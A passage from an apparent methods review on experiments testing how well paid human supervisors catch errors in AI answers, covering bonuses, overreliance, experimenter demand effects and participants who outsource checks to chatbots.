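| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | 64.9% |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% on sentences where the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. But where the fact-checker was wrong, accuracy fell from 61.4% without help to roughly 45%, an estimate based on the averages. The bonus did not reduce this overreliance. Among raters who could earn it, those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters on the fact-checker's mistakes. The bonus slowed raters by about the same amount with each form of help.

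Practice seems to have helped more than money. When Jain and colleagues later invited the whole pool of raters back, accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of the increase may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences was 74.1%. The quotations no longer gave the more experienced raters a significant advantage, and seeing everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. A bonus tested on beginners may therefore affect experienced supervisors differently, as the quotations did.

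In their first study, Recchia and colleagues also combined a bonus with assistance. Half of the 192 participants knew about a £6 bonus, which depended on how much the chatbot's model improved when it imitated their questioning. Separately, half read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on participants' accuracy, the probability they assigned to the right answer, or how far they followed the chatbot.

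The bonus was hard to understand and almost impossible to earn. The best participant's questioning style brought the model to 84.9%, just short of the 85% required for the bonus. The study was also too small to detect a modest effect. Each person answered only four questions, so comparing the two halves of the sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about nine percentage points.

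Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% for participants who read them and 69% for those who did not. It did help when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot had originally been wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Participants succeeded by drawing out contradictions or putting together what the chatbot said in only 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192.

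The second study gave people much more time and money. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each researched 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, after seeing answers from GPT-4 that were right 75% of the time. The freelancers aimed to spend about 20 minutes online per question, and half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The first 67 earned a flat $17.50 per question, and the other 39 also earned $15 for each correct answer.

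| Group | Without the accuracy bonus | With the accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer only | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and research suggestions | 72% | 75% |

Recchia and colleagues did not assign the bonus at random. The second wave's instructions also differed by explicitly allowing more than 20 minutes per question, though few people took longer. The small rise among people with research suggestions could therefore have several causes. In both waves, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when those answers were wrong.

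The $15 bonus was also a weaker incentive than it looks. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would average $11.25 per question, and someone who got 90% right would average $13.50, so being that much more accurate than GPT-4 earned an extra $2.25 per question.

At least some people could score about 90%. Another ten participants researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people in the main study. The standard deviation of the ten scores was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among people who saw only GPT-4's answers. Those people's scores clustered just below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer, which suggests that many of them mostly deferred to GPT-4.

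### Rewards, penalties and reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that a larger reward reduced overreliance when people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Jain and colleagues note that this contradicts their own finding that money left overreliance unchanged. One possible reason is that anybody can check a route through a maze by tracing it, so extra effort reliably exposes a mistake, whereas more time with a search engine may not settle a disputed fact, particularly when the AI's reasoning is misleading. The 80% threshold may also have given Jain and colleagues' raters too little reason to resist the AI. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether either explanation is right.

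Penalties are another way to raise the stakes. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The first paid 50 cents for a correct final answer. The second also deducted 80 cents for a wrong one, which raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30. The third paid the 50 cents only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

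With the penalty, people took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. One would expect this on a task that unaided people get right about 55% of the time, since taking more care helps little if you don't know what to look for. The AI's advice was no more accurate, because the researchers had chosen reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. They also guaranteed everyone $20 an hour, which would have reduced the penalty for the weakest performers.

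The time limit did more damage, reducing the average time people took from about 30 seconds to about 20 and lowering their accuracy. One participant said they relied on the AI's decision in the timed cases and looked for typos and missing punctuation in the others. Combining a bonus with a deadline may therefore reduce the checking that the bonus is meant to encourage.

*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a larger trial of penalties. It was due to finish on 7 October 2026, but its registry entry contains no results. The plan was for 400 people to count objects in pictures under time pressure. They would earn 25 cents for each correct answer and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each wrong one, depending on their group. Each participant would do 30 tasks with access to an AI's answers and 30 without,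 then say how much they would pay to have the AI for another 30.

The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so accepting its answer unread earns an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents, depending on the penalty. Participants click once to see the AI's answer and again to use it, so the researchers can distinguish people who consult the AI from people who copy it. The trial should be able to detect a change in accuracy of about two percentage points when people have the AI. With about 133 people in each penalty group, that change would have to differ by nearly five points between two groups for the trial to detect the difference. Every group faces a penalty, so the trial can't show whether introducing one matters.

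### What a null result can mean

When a bonus doesn't raise the detection rate, the supervisors may already be trying hard, or they may lack the ability to find more errors. The bonus may also be too small or remote to affect their effort, or the sample may be too small to show a real improvement.

Suppose supervisors find errors only by checking answers and flag every error they find. The detection rate is then the share of answers they check multiplied by the chance that a check exposes an error. The table shows what might happen when a researcher raises the bonus.

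| Situation | Share of answers checked | Chance that a check exposes an error | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay works | 50% → 80% | 60% | 30% → 48% |
| Ability is the limit | 50% → 80% | 10% | 5% → 8% |
| The bonus is too small or remote | 50% → 50% | 60% | 30% → 30% |
| Effort is already high | 95% → 95% | 60% | 57% → 57% |

In the second row, the bonus has the same effect on effort as in the first, but detection rises by only three points instead of 18. Most experimenters would report that as no effect. They need records of which answers people checked to distinguish this case from the last two rows.

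Time spent is a useful but ambiguous measure of effort, because people can spend longer worrying about an answer without examining it. Logging which sources they open gives better evidence. If a bonus improves supervisors' private estimates of how likely each answer is to be wrong but not their verdicts, they are unwilling to act on those estimates.

Testing several pay levels helps show whether a bonus is too small. In Nairobi, students took about as long with the small bonus as with none, and only a bonus a hundred times larger made them slow down. A researcher who had tested only the small bonus would have concluded that money did not affect effort. An oversight experiment could include a flat fee, an ordinary bonus and one several times larger, with the largest worth much more to the supervisor than the effort of a check. To test whether a bonus is too remote, the researcher can pay another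 group the same amount on average, but for each correct verdict instead of as a prize for reaching a target.

If even the largest bonus doesn't change how much people check, they may already be working as hard as they can, as many people seem to on the slider task. To test this, the experiment can include a group that has to open a source and write a reason before every verdict. If this group checks far more answers and catches far more errors than the flat-fee group, the flat-fee group had effort to spare, but if both measures are about the same, it probably didn't.

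Giving supervisors more training or time can show whether ability limits their performance, but the researcher should vary it separately from pay. Camerer and Hogarth's framework suggests that higher pay may help only once people have enough skill for extra effort to make a difference. Suppose a larger bonus raises the detection rate from 20% to 22% among untrained supervisors and from 35% to 55% among trained ones. An experiment with only untrained people would suggest that pay hardly matters. If the researcher instead gave one group both training and the larger bonus, its detection rate would be 35 points higher than that of a group with neither, but the researcher couldn't tell how much each contributed.

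A small sample can miss a real effect, so the researcher should decide beforehand how large an improvement would be worth paying for. If the answer is five percentage points, a null result is evidence against the bonus only when the confidence interval excludes a gain that large. The Nairobi intervals do so for the two most abstract puzzles, ruling out gains of more than three or four points. The fact-checking result is inconclusive because the data are still consistent with a gain of eight points.

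## Detecting and limiting experimenter demand effects

When a larger bonus raises the detection rate, money may not be the only reason. A participant who reads that every caught error pays £2 also learns that the researcher wants errors caught, and may reject more answers to please the researcher. This is a demand effect, a change in behaviour caused by participants' beliefs about what the researcher wants or expects.

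The psychologist Martin Orne raised the problem of demand effects in 1962. As Mummolo and Peterson (2018) recount in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Orne thought that participants try to be "good subjects" by working out the hypothesis from the recruitment notice, the researcher's manner and the task itself, then behaving as it predicts. In 2010 the economist Daniel Zizzo distinguished this social pressure from a purely cognitive source of demand effects, in which participants treat the instructions as information about what the task requires. This can change their behaviour even if they don't want to please anyone.

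The cognitive source can have a large effect on supervision. Take the supervisor from the earlier signal detection example, whose *d′* is 1.25. If they think the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, they catch only about 4% of errors at their best threshold. If a warning leads them to think it is wrong 25% of the time, they catch 40% at their new best threshold. Making the study anonymous might weaken a wish to please the experimenter, but it wouldn't correct this supervisor's estimate of the error rate.

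### Why supervision studies are exposed

The review *Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)* builds on a framework by Corneille and Lush in which demand effects require participants to form a hypothesis, have a motive to act on it, and find a way to do so. Mummolo and Peterson argue that online survey experiments make this difficult because each participant usually sees one version of the materials and would have to guess what the other versions look like and how the answers should differ.

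Asking people to check an AI's answers implies that some are wrong and that a good participant will find them. Participants who want to please the experimenter can simply click "reject" more often, whereas finding more errors takes knowledge or work. A wish to please will therefore often raise the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate. Running the study on a computer doesn't remove the problem. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025) note that researchers in their field give it less attention because they think computerized procedures are immune to some of these influences.

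Warning participants that the AI may mislead them can make them more suspicious than they would be at work, where the same system has a friendly logo and they have deadlines to meet. But removing every warning isn't always right. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) point out in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* that the experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority, such as an employer. The response to what that authority wants is then part of what the researcher is trying to measure. If a hospital tells its staff to distrust an AI's summaries, a study of those staff should include that instruction in the hospital's words.

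A warning that only one group sees is a more serious danger. Suppose a researcher shows half the participants explanations of the AI's answers and a note that explanations can be misleading. If that group catches more errors, the explanations may have helped, or the note may have made people object more often. Giving both groups the same general warning removes the difference in warnings.

Demand effects can also work against the hypothesis. A researcher might predict that persuasive explanations will make people miss errors, while participants think their job is to catch as many as possible. Their wish to please the researcher should then shrink the predicted effect, so the effect is more convincing if it still appears.

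### Putting bounds on the effect

Researchers can rarely observe what participants would have done without any thought of the researcher's wishes. De Quidt and colleagues' solution is to create demand deliberately, in both directions, and see how far behaviour moves:

1. Randomly assign some participants to read that the researcher expects a high response, and others to read that the researcher expects a low one.
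2. Keep everything else the same and calculate the average response in each group.
3. Use the two averages as the upper and lower bounds on the natural response, meaning what people would do if they weren't trying to please the researcher.

In a supervision study, the weak version of the signal could tell one group, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will reject more answers than they normally would," and tell the other group the same thing with "fewer" in place of "more". Both statements can be true, because the signal is part of the instructions and the researcher expects it to push people in the stated direction. The strong version tells participants that they will "do us a favor" by rejecting more, or fewer, answers than usual.

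The method rests on two main assumptions. The first, monotonicity, is that asking people to do more of something doesn't make them do less of it on average. Some people may defy the researcher, as long as they don't outweigh those who comply. De Quidt and colleagues tested this by having 999 people make a choice without a signal and then repeat it with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

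The second assumption is that the signals are strong enough to overcome whatever participants had already inferred. De Quidt and colleagues model this with Bayesian updating. Let *h*₁ be +1 if the study's design hints that the researcher wants a high response and −1 if it hints at a low one, and let *p*₁ be how informative participants think that hint is, from 0 to 1. Let *h*₂ and *p*₂ describe the added signal in the same way. The participant's resulting belief is

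*b* = (*h*₁*p*₁ + *h*₂*p*₂) / (1 + *h*₁*p*₁*h*₂*p*₂).

A positive *b* means that participants think the researcher wants a high response. Suppose instructions to hunt for mistakes set *p*₁ to 0.4, and the researcher then signals a preference for fewer rejections. If *p*₂ is 0.3, *b* is still positive, at 0.11. Even the group that gets this signal rejects too many answers in order to please the researcher, so its average isn't a valid lower bound. If *p*₂ is 0.6, *b* falls to −0.26 and the average is a valid lower bound.

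De Quidt and colleagues think weak signals are enough for most studies, since few designs reveal the experimenter's aims as clearly as an explicit statement does. They compared their signals with five earlier experiments on giving money to a stranger, which varied participants' anonymity or had a white foreigner present in Sierra Leone. Those changes reduced giving by about 21% on average. Giving differed by 17% between opposite weak signals and by 42% between opposite strong ones. The comparison is loose because anonymity can affect generosity directly, but it suggests weak signals may be slightly too weak when a design gives a strong hint. A study that tells people to look for an AI's mistakes should probably use strong signals as well as weak ones.

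### Bounds for a level and for a treatment effect

Suppose a researcher tests whether a checklist helps supervisors catch errors, and finds that the detection rate is 42% without it and 47% with it. The researcher then runs both conditions with each signal.

| Signal | Without checklist | With checklist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects more rejections | 46% | 51% | 5 points |
| None | 42% | 47% | 5 points |
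| Expects fewer rejections | 38% | 43% | 5 points |

The bounds on the natural detection rate without the checklist are 38% and 46%. This gap of eight points is larger than the checklist's effect, but that doesn't mean demand produced the effect. A wish to please can shift both groups by the same amount and leave the difference between them untouched. If *T* is the true effect, and *L*₁ and *L*₀ are the shifts due to demand with and without the checklist, then

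observed effect = *T* + *L*₁ − *L*₀.

Demand effects bias the estimated treatment effect only when they shift behavior differently in the treatment and control groups. Randomization can't prevent this, because participants may infer what the researcher wants from the treatment itself, such as a checklist.

The most cautious bounds on the effect come from assuming that demand pushed the two groups in opposite directions. The lower bound compares checklist users who read that the researcher expected few rejections with non-users who read that the researcher expected many, which gives 43 − 46, or −3 points. The upper bound uses the opposite comparison, which gives 51 − 38, or 13 points. This range includes zero, so the researcher couldn't rule out that the checklist had no effect. The range is 16 points wide because it combines the eight-point gaps in both groups.

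That worst case is a strict test for two groups with nearly identical instructions. A researcher willing to assume more can compare groups that read the same signal, so that both have a similar idea of what the researcher wants. Here the difference between groups is five points under either signal, which supports the original result. If the signals moved one group more than the other, the two comparisons would give different estimates, and de Quidt and colleagues suggest averaging them. The method works best with strong signals that leave little doubt about what the researcher wants. Weaker signals can even increase the bias if demand had already pushed both groups in one direction and the signal points in the other.

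In supervision experiments, it also helps to calculate bounds for false alarms. Suppose the group without the checklist wrongly rejects 14% of correct answers when the signal asks for more rejections and 10% when it asks for fewer. With detection rates of 46% and 38%, respectively, *d′* is about 0.98 under both signals. The signals changed how readily participants objected, but not how well they told right answers from wrong ones. A claim about *d′* would therefore be more robust to demand effects than a claim about the detection rate.

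The main drawback is the need for more participants, because two signals for each of two conditions require four additional groups. Each group's average also has its own sampling error. With 100 people in each group and detection rates that vary by 20 points between people, the eight-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 14 points. The *Online Appendix* to de Quidt and colleagues' working paper provides a Stata program, demandbounds, that includes sampling error in the bounds.

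A cheaper option is to add the signal to a few extra cases at the end of the session. When de Quidt and colleagues tried this with two games, the bounds were similar to those from separate groups. A supervision study would need new cases of matched difficulty, since people would remember the ones they had already judged.

### How large demand effects are

De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks. The table gives the gap between average responses under opposite signals, in standard deviations.

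| Task | Weak signals | Strong signals |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing keys for no bonus | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Pressing keys for a bonus | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Investing in a risky project | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Giving money to a stranger | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Returning money to a trusting partner | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 0.13 | 0.60 |

An average of 0.13 is small, but its importance depends on the size of the effect under study. If detection rates vary by 20 points between supervisors, 0.13 amounts to 2.6 points, about half of the checklist's effect. The average gap under strong signals would be 12 points.

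The treatment effect in the key-pressing task was large enough to remain positive under both weak and strong demand signals. Participants alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, and a bonus of one cent per 100 points raised their average score by 541 points. The bounds on that effect were 530 to 588 points under weak signals and 177 to 949 under strong ones.

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether telling people the hypothesis changes the conclusions of political survey experiments. They repeated five well-known designs in surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, people chose between news stories from different outlets. The researchers told some respondents nothing about the purpose, gave others a hint and told others the full hypothesis. In another version, they told different groups to expect opposite results. Neither approach made people more likely to confirm what they had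 read.

One explanation is that many respondents weren't paying attention. In the news experiment, stating the hypothesis outright raised the share of respondents who could later pick it from a list by only 19 percentage points. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses the objection that people who don't take in the instructions can't act on them. This objection makes the result less reassuring for oversight experiments, where researchers recruit attentive people and test whether they understood the task. In de Quidt and colleagues' representative panel, attentive participants responded more strongly to the signals.

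Mummolo and Peterson also looked at people who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment in the same survey, and so might be good at guessing the next one. The treatment effect was six percentage points larger in this group, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even if this difference came entirely from demand, it would inflate the average effect by only two to three points. When they subtracted three points from each of 40 effects in other survey experiments, only two lost statistical significance. But a three-point bias would account for most of a five-point improvement in detection.

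*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tests how much an ill-intentioned researcher could distort an experiment's results. The researchers strongly signaled the behavior they wanted, in opposite directions for the two sides of a comparison, using 236 students, 756 people from Mechanical Turk and 732 from Prolific. In one task, students divided $20 between themselves and a food bank. Without any signal, matching each donation raised the amount the charity received by $7.65. When the researchers asked for smaller gifts with the match and larger gifts without it, the match still raised the amount by $6.20.

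The directional findings persisted in all three samples. However, in both online samples, demand signals created an apparent effect on a question about patience, where the researchers expected none. Large samples make estimates precise enough for a small bias to look like a real result. An oversight study that reports a small but statistically significant effect from several hundred online participants is therefore more vulnerable to this bias than one that finds a large effect.

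More recent work mostly agrees. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 Prolific participants the experiment's hypothesis. The three experiments used a giving game, a moral dilemma and an attempt to change attitudes towards a group. Knowing the hypothesis changed what participants believed about the study's purpose but had no detectable effect on their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from the wider evidence that good design is normally enough and that bounding works well when doubts remain.

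*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* provides the main reason for caution. It combined 252 results from 52 studies and found that explicit cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The effects varied so much that the prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.46 to 0.89. For detection rates with a standard deviation of 20 points, that range runs from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about 18. The small average is therefore a poor guide to the effect in a particular supervision task, especially one whose instructions tell people to look for mistakes. Researchers who expect an effect of only a few points should measure demand in their own task.

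### Whether performance pay removes demand effects

Economists often expect pay to reduce demand effects, because participants who distort their choices to please the researcher lose money. De Quidt and colleagues found mixed support for this. In tasks where they compared hypothetical choices with choices for real money, people responded about equally to signals of what the researcher wanted. The stakes were only about a dollar, so larger sums might have made a difference.

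In the key-pressing task, a one-cent bonus cut the response to strong signals of what the researcher wanted from 0.78 to 0.23 standard deviations. People on the bonus may still have cared about pleasing the researcher. De Quidt and colleagues estimate that doing so was worth about 0.2 cents per 100 points to them, which is a large part of the motivation to press keys without a bonus but a much smaller part with one. People on the bonus were also already working harder, so the same additional motive produced less extra output.

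How well pay protects a supervision study from demand effects depends on how much money supervisors lose by doing what they think the researcher wants. Under the earlier rule, a miss costs 80 pence and a false alarm costs 30, so supervisors should reject an answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds 27%. Rejecting an answer with a 25% chance of being wrong loses only 2.5 pence on average, while rejecting one with a 5% chance loses 24.5 pence. The rule therefore discourages supervisors from rejecting answers that are very likely correct, but does little to stop them from being slightly more suspicious than they would otherwise be.

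An accuracy bonus also can't cancel participants' wish to please the researcher, because both encourage them to check more answers. If a researcher compares a flat fee with a bonus, the bonus may change behaviour partly because it shows participants what the researcher wants. To separate this effect from that of the money, the researcher can tell both groups that careful checking is the aim. Alternatively, the researcher can tell some participants in each group that more checking is expected and others that less is expected, then compare the resulting gap in checking between the two groups.

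Mummolo and Peterson showed that money can create demand effects. They offered some respondents 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, this increased the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on support for war against democracies. It had no detectable effect in the samples from the survey company Qualtrics, where fewer people seemed to take in the instructions. A bonus for caught errors with no penalty for false alarms is similar to that offer, because it pays people for a high detection rate whether or not they can tell which answers are wrong.

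### Remedies and their costs

Neutral wording is the easiest way to limit demand effects. "Decide whether to accept or reject each answer" reveals less about what the experimenters expect than "Find the AI's mistakes", and experimenters can add that an answer may be right or wrong. But if the wording is too vague, people may be unsure whether they should check the answers, and may miss errors because they misunderstood the task. Experimenters can compare a few versions in a pilot and ask participants what they thought they had to do.

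Between-subject assignment, which Jain and colleagues used for their forms of AI assistance, shows each person only one condition and so hides the comparison being tested. It needs more participants because differences between people add noise. If people's scores in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, it takes four times as many participants to reach the same precision as showing everyone both conditions. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston recommended in 2021 that survey researchers use repeated measures whenever possible, after finding little sign of distortion. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that their advice rests on six experiments with convenience samples of fairly professional respondents. In an oversight experiment, someone who sees the same AI with and without a warning can easily guess what the study is about, so the extra participants are usually worth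 paying for.

Researchers can hide the hypothesis without lying by describing the study truthfully but broadly. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) told 21 volunteers that the research was about how people use AI writing tools. It actually tested whether a warning about AI-detection software changed what they wrote. The warning, in neutral language on a yellow background, stated that software would analyse their text but not how they should respond. The second half of the study misled participants, because Tabach asked 251 judges which of two texts a human had written without telling them that both writers had used the same chatbot. Everything in the instructions has to be true, as with pay. Even a truthful broad description leaves participants free to form a wrong theory, and the researcher should explain the full purpose afterwards.

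A less obvious approach is to give participants a different main task. They might write a short briefing from claims supplied by an AI, with pay that depends on the briefing's accuracy. The researcher counts how many false claims they leave out. This measures whether people notice errors without being asked to look for them, which is closer to what many jobs require. However, writing takes time and attention away from checking, and someone may leave out a false claim only because it is dull. The detection rate will probably be lower and harder to interpret, so this design is a poor way to measure supervisors' best performance.

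Researchers can measure how much suspicion the instructions create by giving some participants clean cases, which are blocks of answers with no errors. Beforehand, they truthfully tell everyone that a block may contain several errors or none. If people wrongly reject 5% of these answers under neutral wording and 12% after a warning, the warning has added seven false alarms per 100 correct answers. Correct answers in a mixed set provide similar information, but the errors people find in that set can also make them suspicious. The drawback of clean cases is that time spent on them adds nothing to the estimate of the detection rate.

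Finally, the researcher can ask participants what they thought the study was about. Tabach put this question last, so it couldn't influence other answers, and let people reply in their own words. Mummolo and Peterson listed six or seven possible hypotheses, which is easier to score but may suggest one that participants hadn't considered. The question takes only a minute. However, a correct guess doesn't show that someone let it affect their behavior, and people may hide what they guessed.

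Dropping everyone who correctly guessed the study's purpose can bias the result. If a warning makes the purpose obvious, the researcher will drop more people from the warned group, and perhaps the most attentive ones. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this by classifying people according to their guess about an earlier experiment, which the treatment of interest could not have affected. An oversight study can do the same with a short, unrelated opening task, then check whether the treatment effect is larger among people who correctly guessed that task's purpose.

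## Participants who let an AI do the task

A bonus for accurate verdicts also rewards participants who paste each case into a chatbot and copy its answer. In a supervision study, this means a second, unrecorded AI is reviewing the first, and the detection rate partly measures how good a model participants have access to.

Higher pay doesn't help here, although it is the usual remedy for supervisors who don't check. In the pilot example, 10 of 40 answers were wrong. Under the rule that passed the earnings check, careful checkers earned £12.10, compared with £6.00 for accepting everything, but they spent an extra 40 minutes that they valued at £6.00. Someone who asks a chatbot about each case might need only ten extra minutes, worth £1.50, and would earn £12.90 if the chatbot caught nine errors and rejected one correct answer. After subtracting the value of their time, careful checkers are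 10 pence better off than if they had accepted everything, and chatbot users are £5.40 better off.

### Standard tasks that AI can do

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can do the tasks that economists use to measure effort. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the instructions and an image for each of eight tasks. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and only exact answers counted as correct.

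| Task | Average of the 23 models | Best model for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Finding two numbers that add up to 10 | 97.6% | 100% |
| Decoding letters | 94.1% | 100% |
| Completing a number sequence | 90.0% | 100% |
| Transcribing distorted text | 77.4% | 100% |
| Copying a string of symbols | 37.0% | 75% |
| Counting zeros | 27.2% | 85% |
| Small Sudoku puzzles | 25.0% | 85% |

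The best single models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 82.5%, but a participant who picked the best model for each task would average 93.1%. At 25 cents per correct answer, every model earned more than it cost to run. The profit on 20 attempts ranged from $2.66 to $3.92, and Belotti and colleagues estimated it at $4.51 for a participant who picked the best model for each task.

The low averages on the last three tasks are weak evidence that participants can't use AI to do them. Belotti and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the model's reasoning, which probably lowered scores most on puzzles that take many steps. A participant doesn't have this limit and can ask a model to write a program that counts the zeros. The models they tested came out between February 2025 and March 2026, and newer versions almost always did better than older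 ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released new generations, so a researcher who wants a task that AI can't do should try it on the current models just before the study.

Promising the models 50 cents per correct answer made no difference, as they averaged 68.6% with the promise and 68.1% when told there was no pay. Belotti and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers can spot AI use by checking whether pay changes performance. The test is weak because pay hardly changes people's output on the slider task either. It also doesn't account for participants, who decide whether to open the chatbot and may well do so more often when the pay is higher.

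Judging factual claims is probably easier to outsource to an AI than counting zeros, because the newer model that Agarwal and colleagues tested classified statements more accurately than their participants had.

### How often participants use AI

Estimates of how many participants use AI vary widely with the platform, the task and how researchers measure AI use. One of the higher figures for Prolific comes from a 2025 paper by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) states that 34% of the participants in that 2025 paper reported using a language model in an online survey. The groups more likely to say they had used AI included newer Prolific users, men and people with a college education, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Excluding AI users can therefore change the make-up of the sample.

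People may not admit to using AI unless they have a reason to. In November 2024, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people on Prolific to write captions for 20 images. Afterwards, 13 of them (6%) said they had used a tool like ChatGPT. The researchers then offered $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would classify any of their captions as AI-generated, and 29 (14%) said it would. But paying for a correct prediction isn't quite the same as paying for honesty. Three of the 13 who had reported using a tool predicted that the software would not flag their captions, and one participant had used ChatGPT only to ask what an umbrella in a picture was for.

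In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin recorded what people copied and pasted during a five-minute survey about drones. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. All the Prolific participants denied using AI.

The most direct evidence comes from chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions they had made between December 2022 and February 2026. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% had used it on a study at least once. But ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that share did not detectably increase over time. The assisted submissions were also concentrated, with 5% of the workers making 64% of them.

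That 1% is probably too low for an oversight experiment. The histories cover only ChatGPT, and about three-quarters of the workers said they used another AI service more than once a month. The figure is also an average over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, and AI use was more common in longer or better-paid ones. For summarizing text, a task where AI use is tempting, Almog and colleagues cite an estimate of about 30% on Prolific. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), a registered trial, should provide better evidence on how economic factors affect AI use. It is due to recruit about 3,000 people on Prolific and run until the end of December 2026.

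AI agents can also complete whole studies without a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, warned that such agents could undermine online surveys. So far they seem to be rare. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, posted in April 2026, Andrew Gordon and colleagues tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk as coming from agents and at most 1% elsewhere, and even the flagged responses looked more like those of older scripted bots.

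Gordon works for Prolific, which funded the study and built the detection tool. In a test, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood objected that outside researchers can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. Even if the results are right, they don't cover a real person asking a chatbot about the difficult cases, which is the likelier problem in a supervision study.

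### How much outsourcing distorts the results

Suppose 15% of participants use an outside model that detects 90% of the errors, while the rest work unaided and detect 40%. If *q* is the share who use the model, *D*ₘ its detection rate and *D*ₕ the rate for unaided people, the study reports

(1 − *q*)*D*ₕ + *qD*ₘ = 0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 90% = 47.5%.

The study therefore overstates human ability by 7.5 percentage points, more than many of the improvements researchers hope to detect. It can also understate ability if participants consult the same model that produced the answers, because the model may repeat its own mistakes. If the model detected only 10% of them, the study would report 35.5%.

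The researcher can estimate *D*ₘ, the outside model's detection rate, by running popular chatbots on the cases, but *q*, the share of participants who used the model, is much harder to find out. If the measured detection rate is 47.5% and the outside model detects 90% of errors, unaided people detect about 45% if 5% of participants used the model, but only 29% if 30% did. A correction based on a guess about AI use is therefore unreliable.

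Comparisons between groups are reliable only if outsourcing is equally common in each group and doesn't weaken the treatment. Suppose a larger bonus has no effect on how well people check, but raises the share who use the model from 10% to 20%. The added model use raises the detection rate from 45% to 50%, so the bonus appears to improve human supervision by five points. Even when outsourcing is equally common in both groups, it can hide part of a real effect. If training raises unaided detection from 40% to 50%, and 15% of each group copy from a model, the measured gain is 8.5 points instead of 10. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation with the same pattern, in which AI use by 10% of participants shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations.

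### What each defence catches

| Defence | What it catches or prevents | What it misses | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised sessions | AI use that the researcher can see | A phone out of view | People who can't attend or don't want to be watched |
| Paste and keystroke records | Long pasted answers | Clicked verdicts and use of a second device | Careful checkers who copy claims into a search engine |
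| Timing | Implausibly fast answers | People who take time to consult a chatbot | Fast, skilled supervisors |
| Tasks that current models fail | Any gain from asking those models | Newer models | Nobody, but the choice of tasks becomes narrow |
| Paid disclosure | People who expect detection | People who expect to get away with it | People whose own writing resembles an AI's |
| Allowing an AI and recording it | All use of the supplied AI | Use of a different AI | Nobody, but the study measures people with AI |

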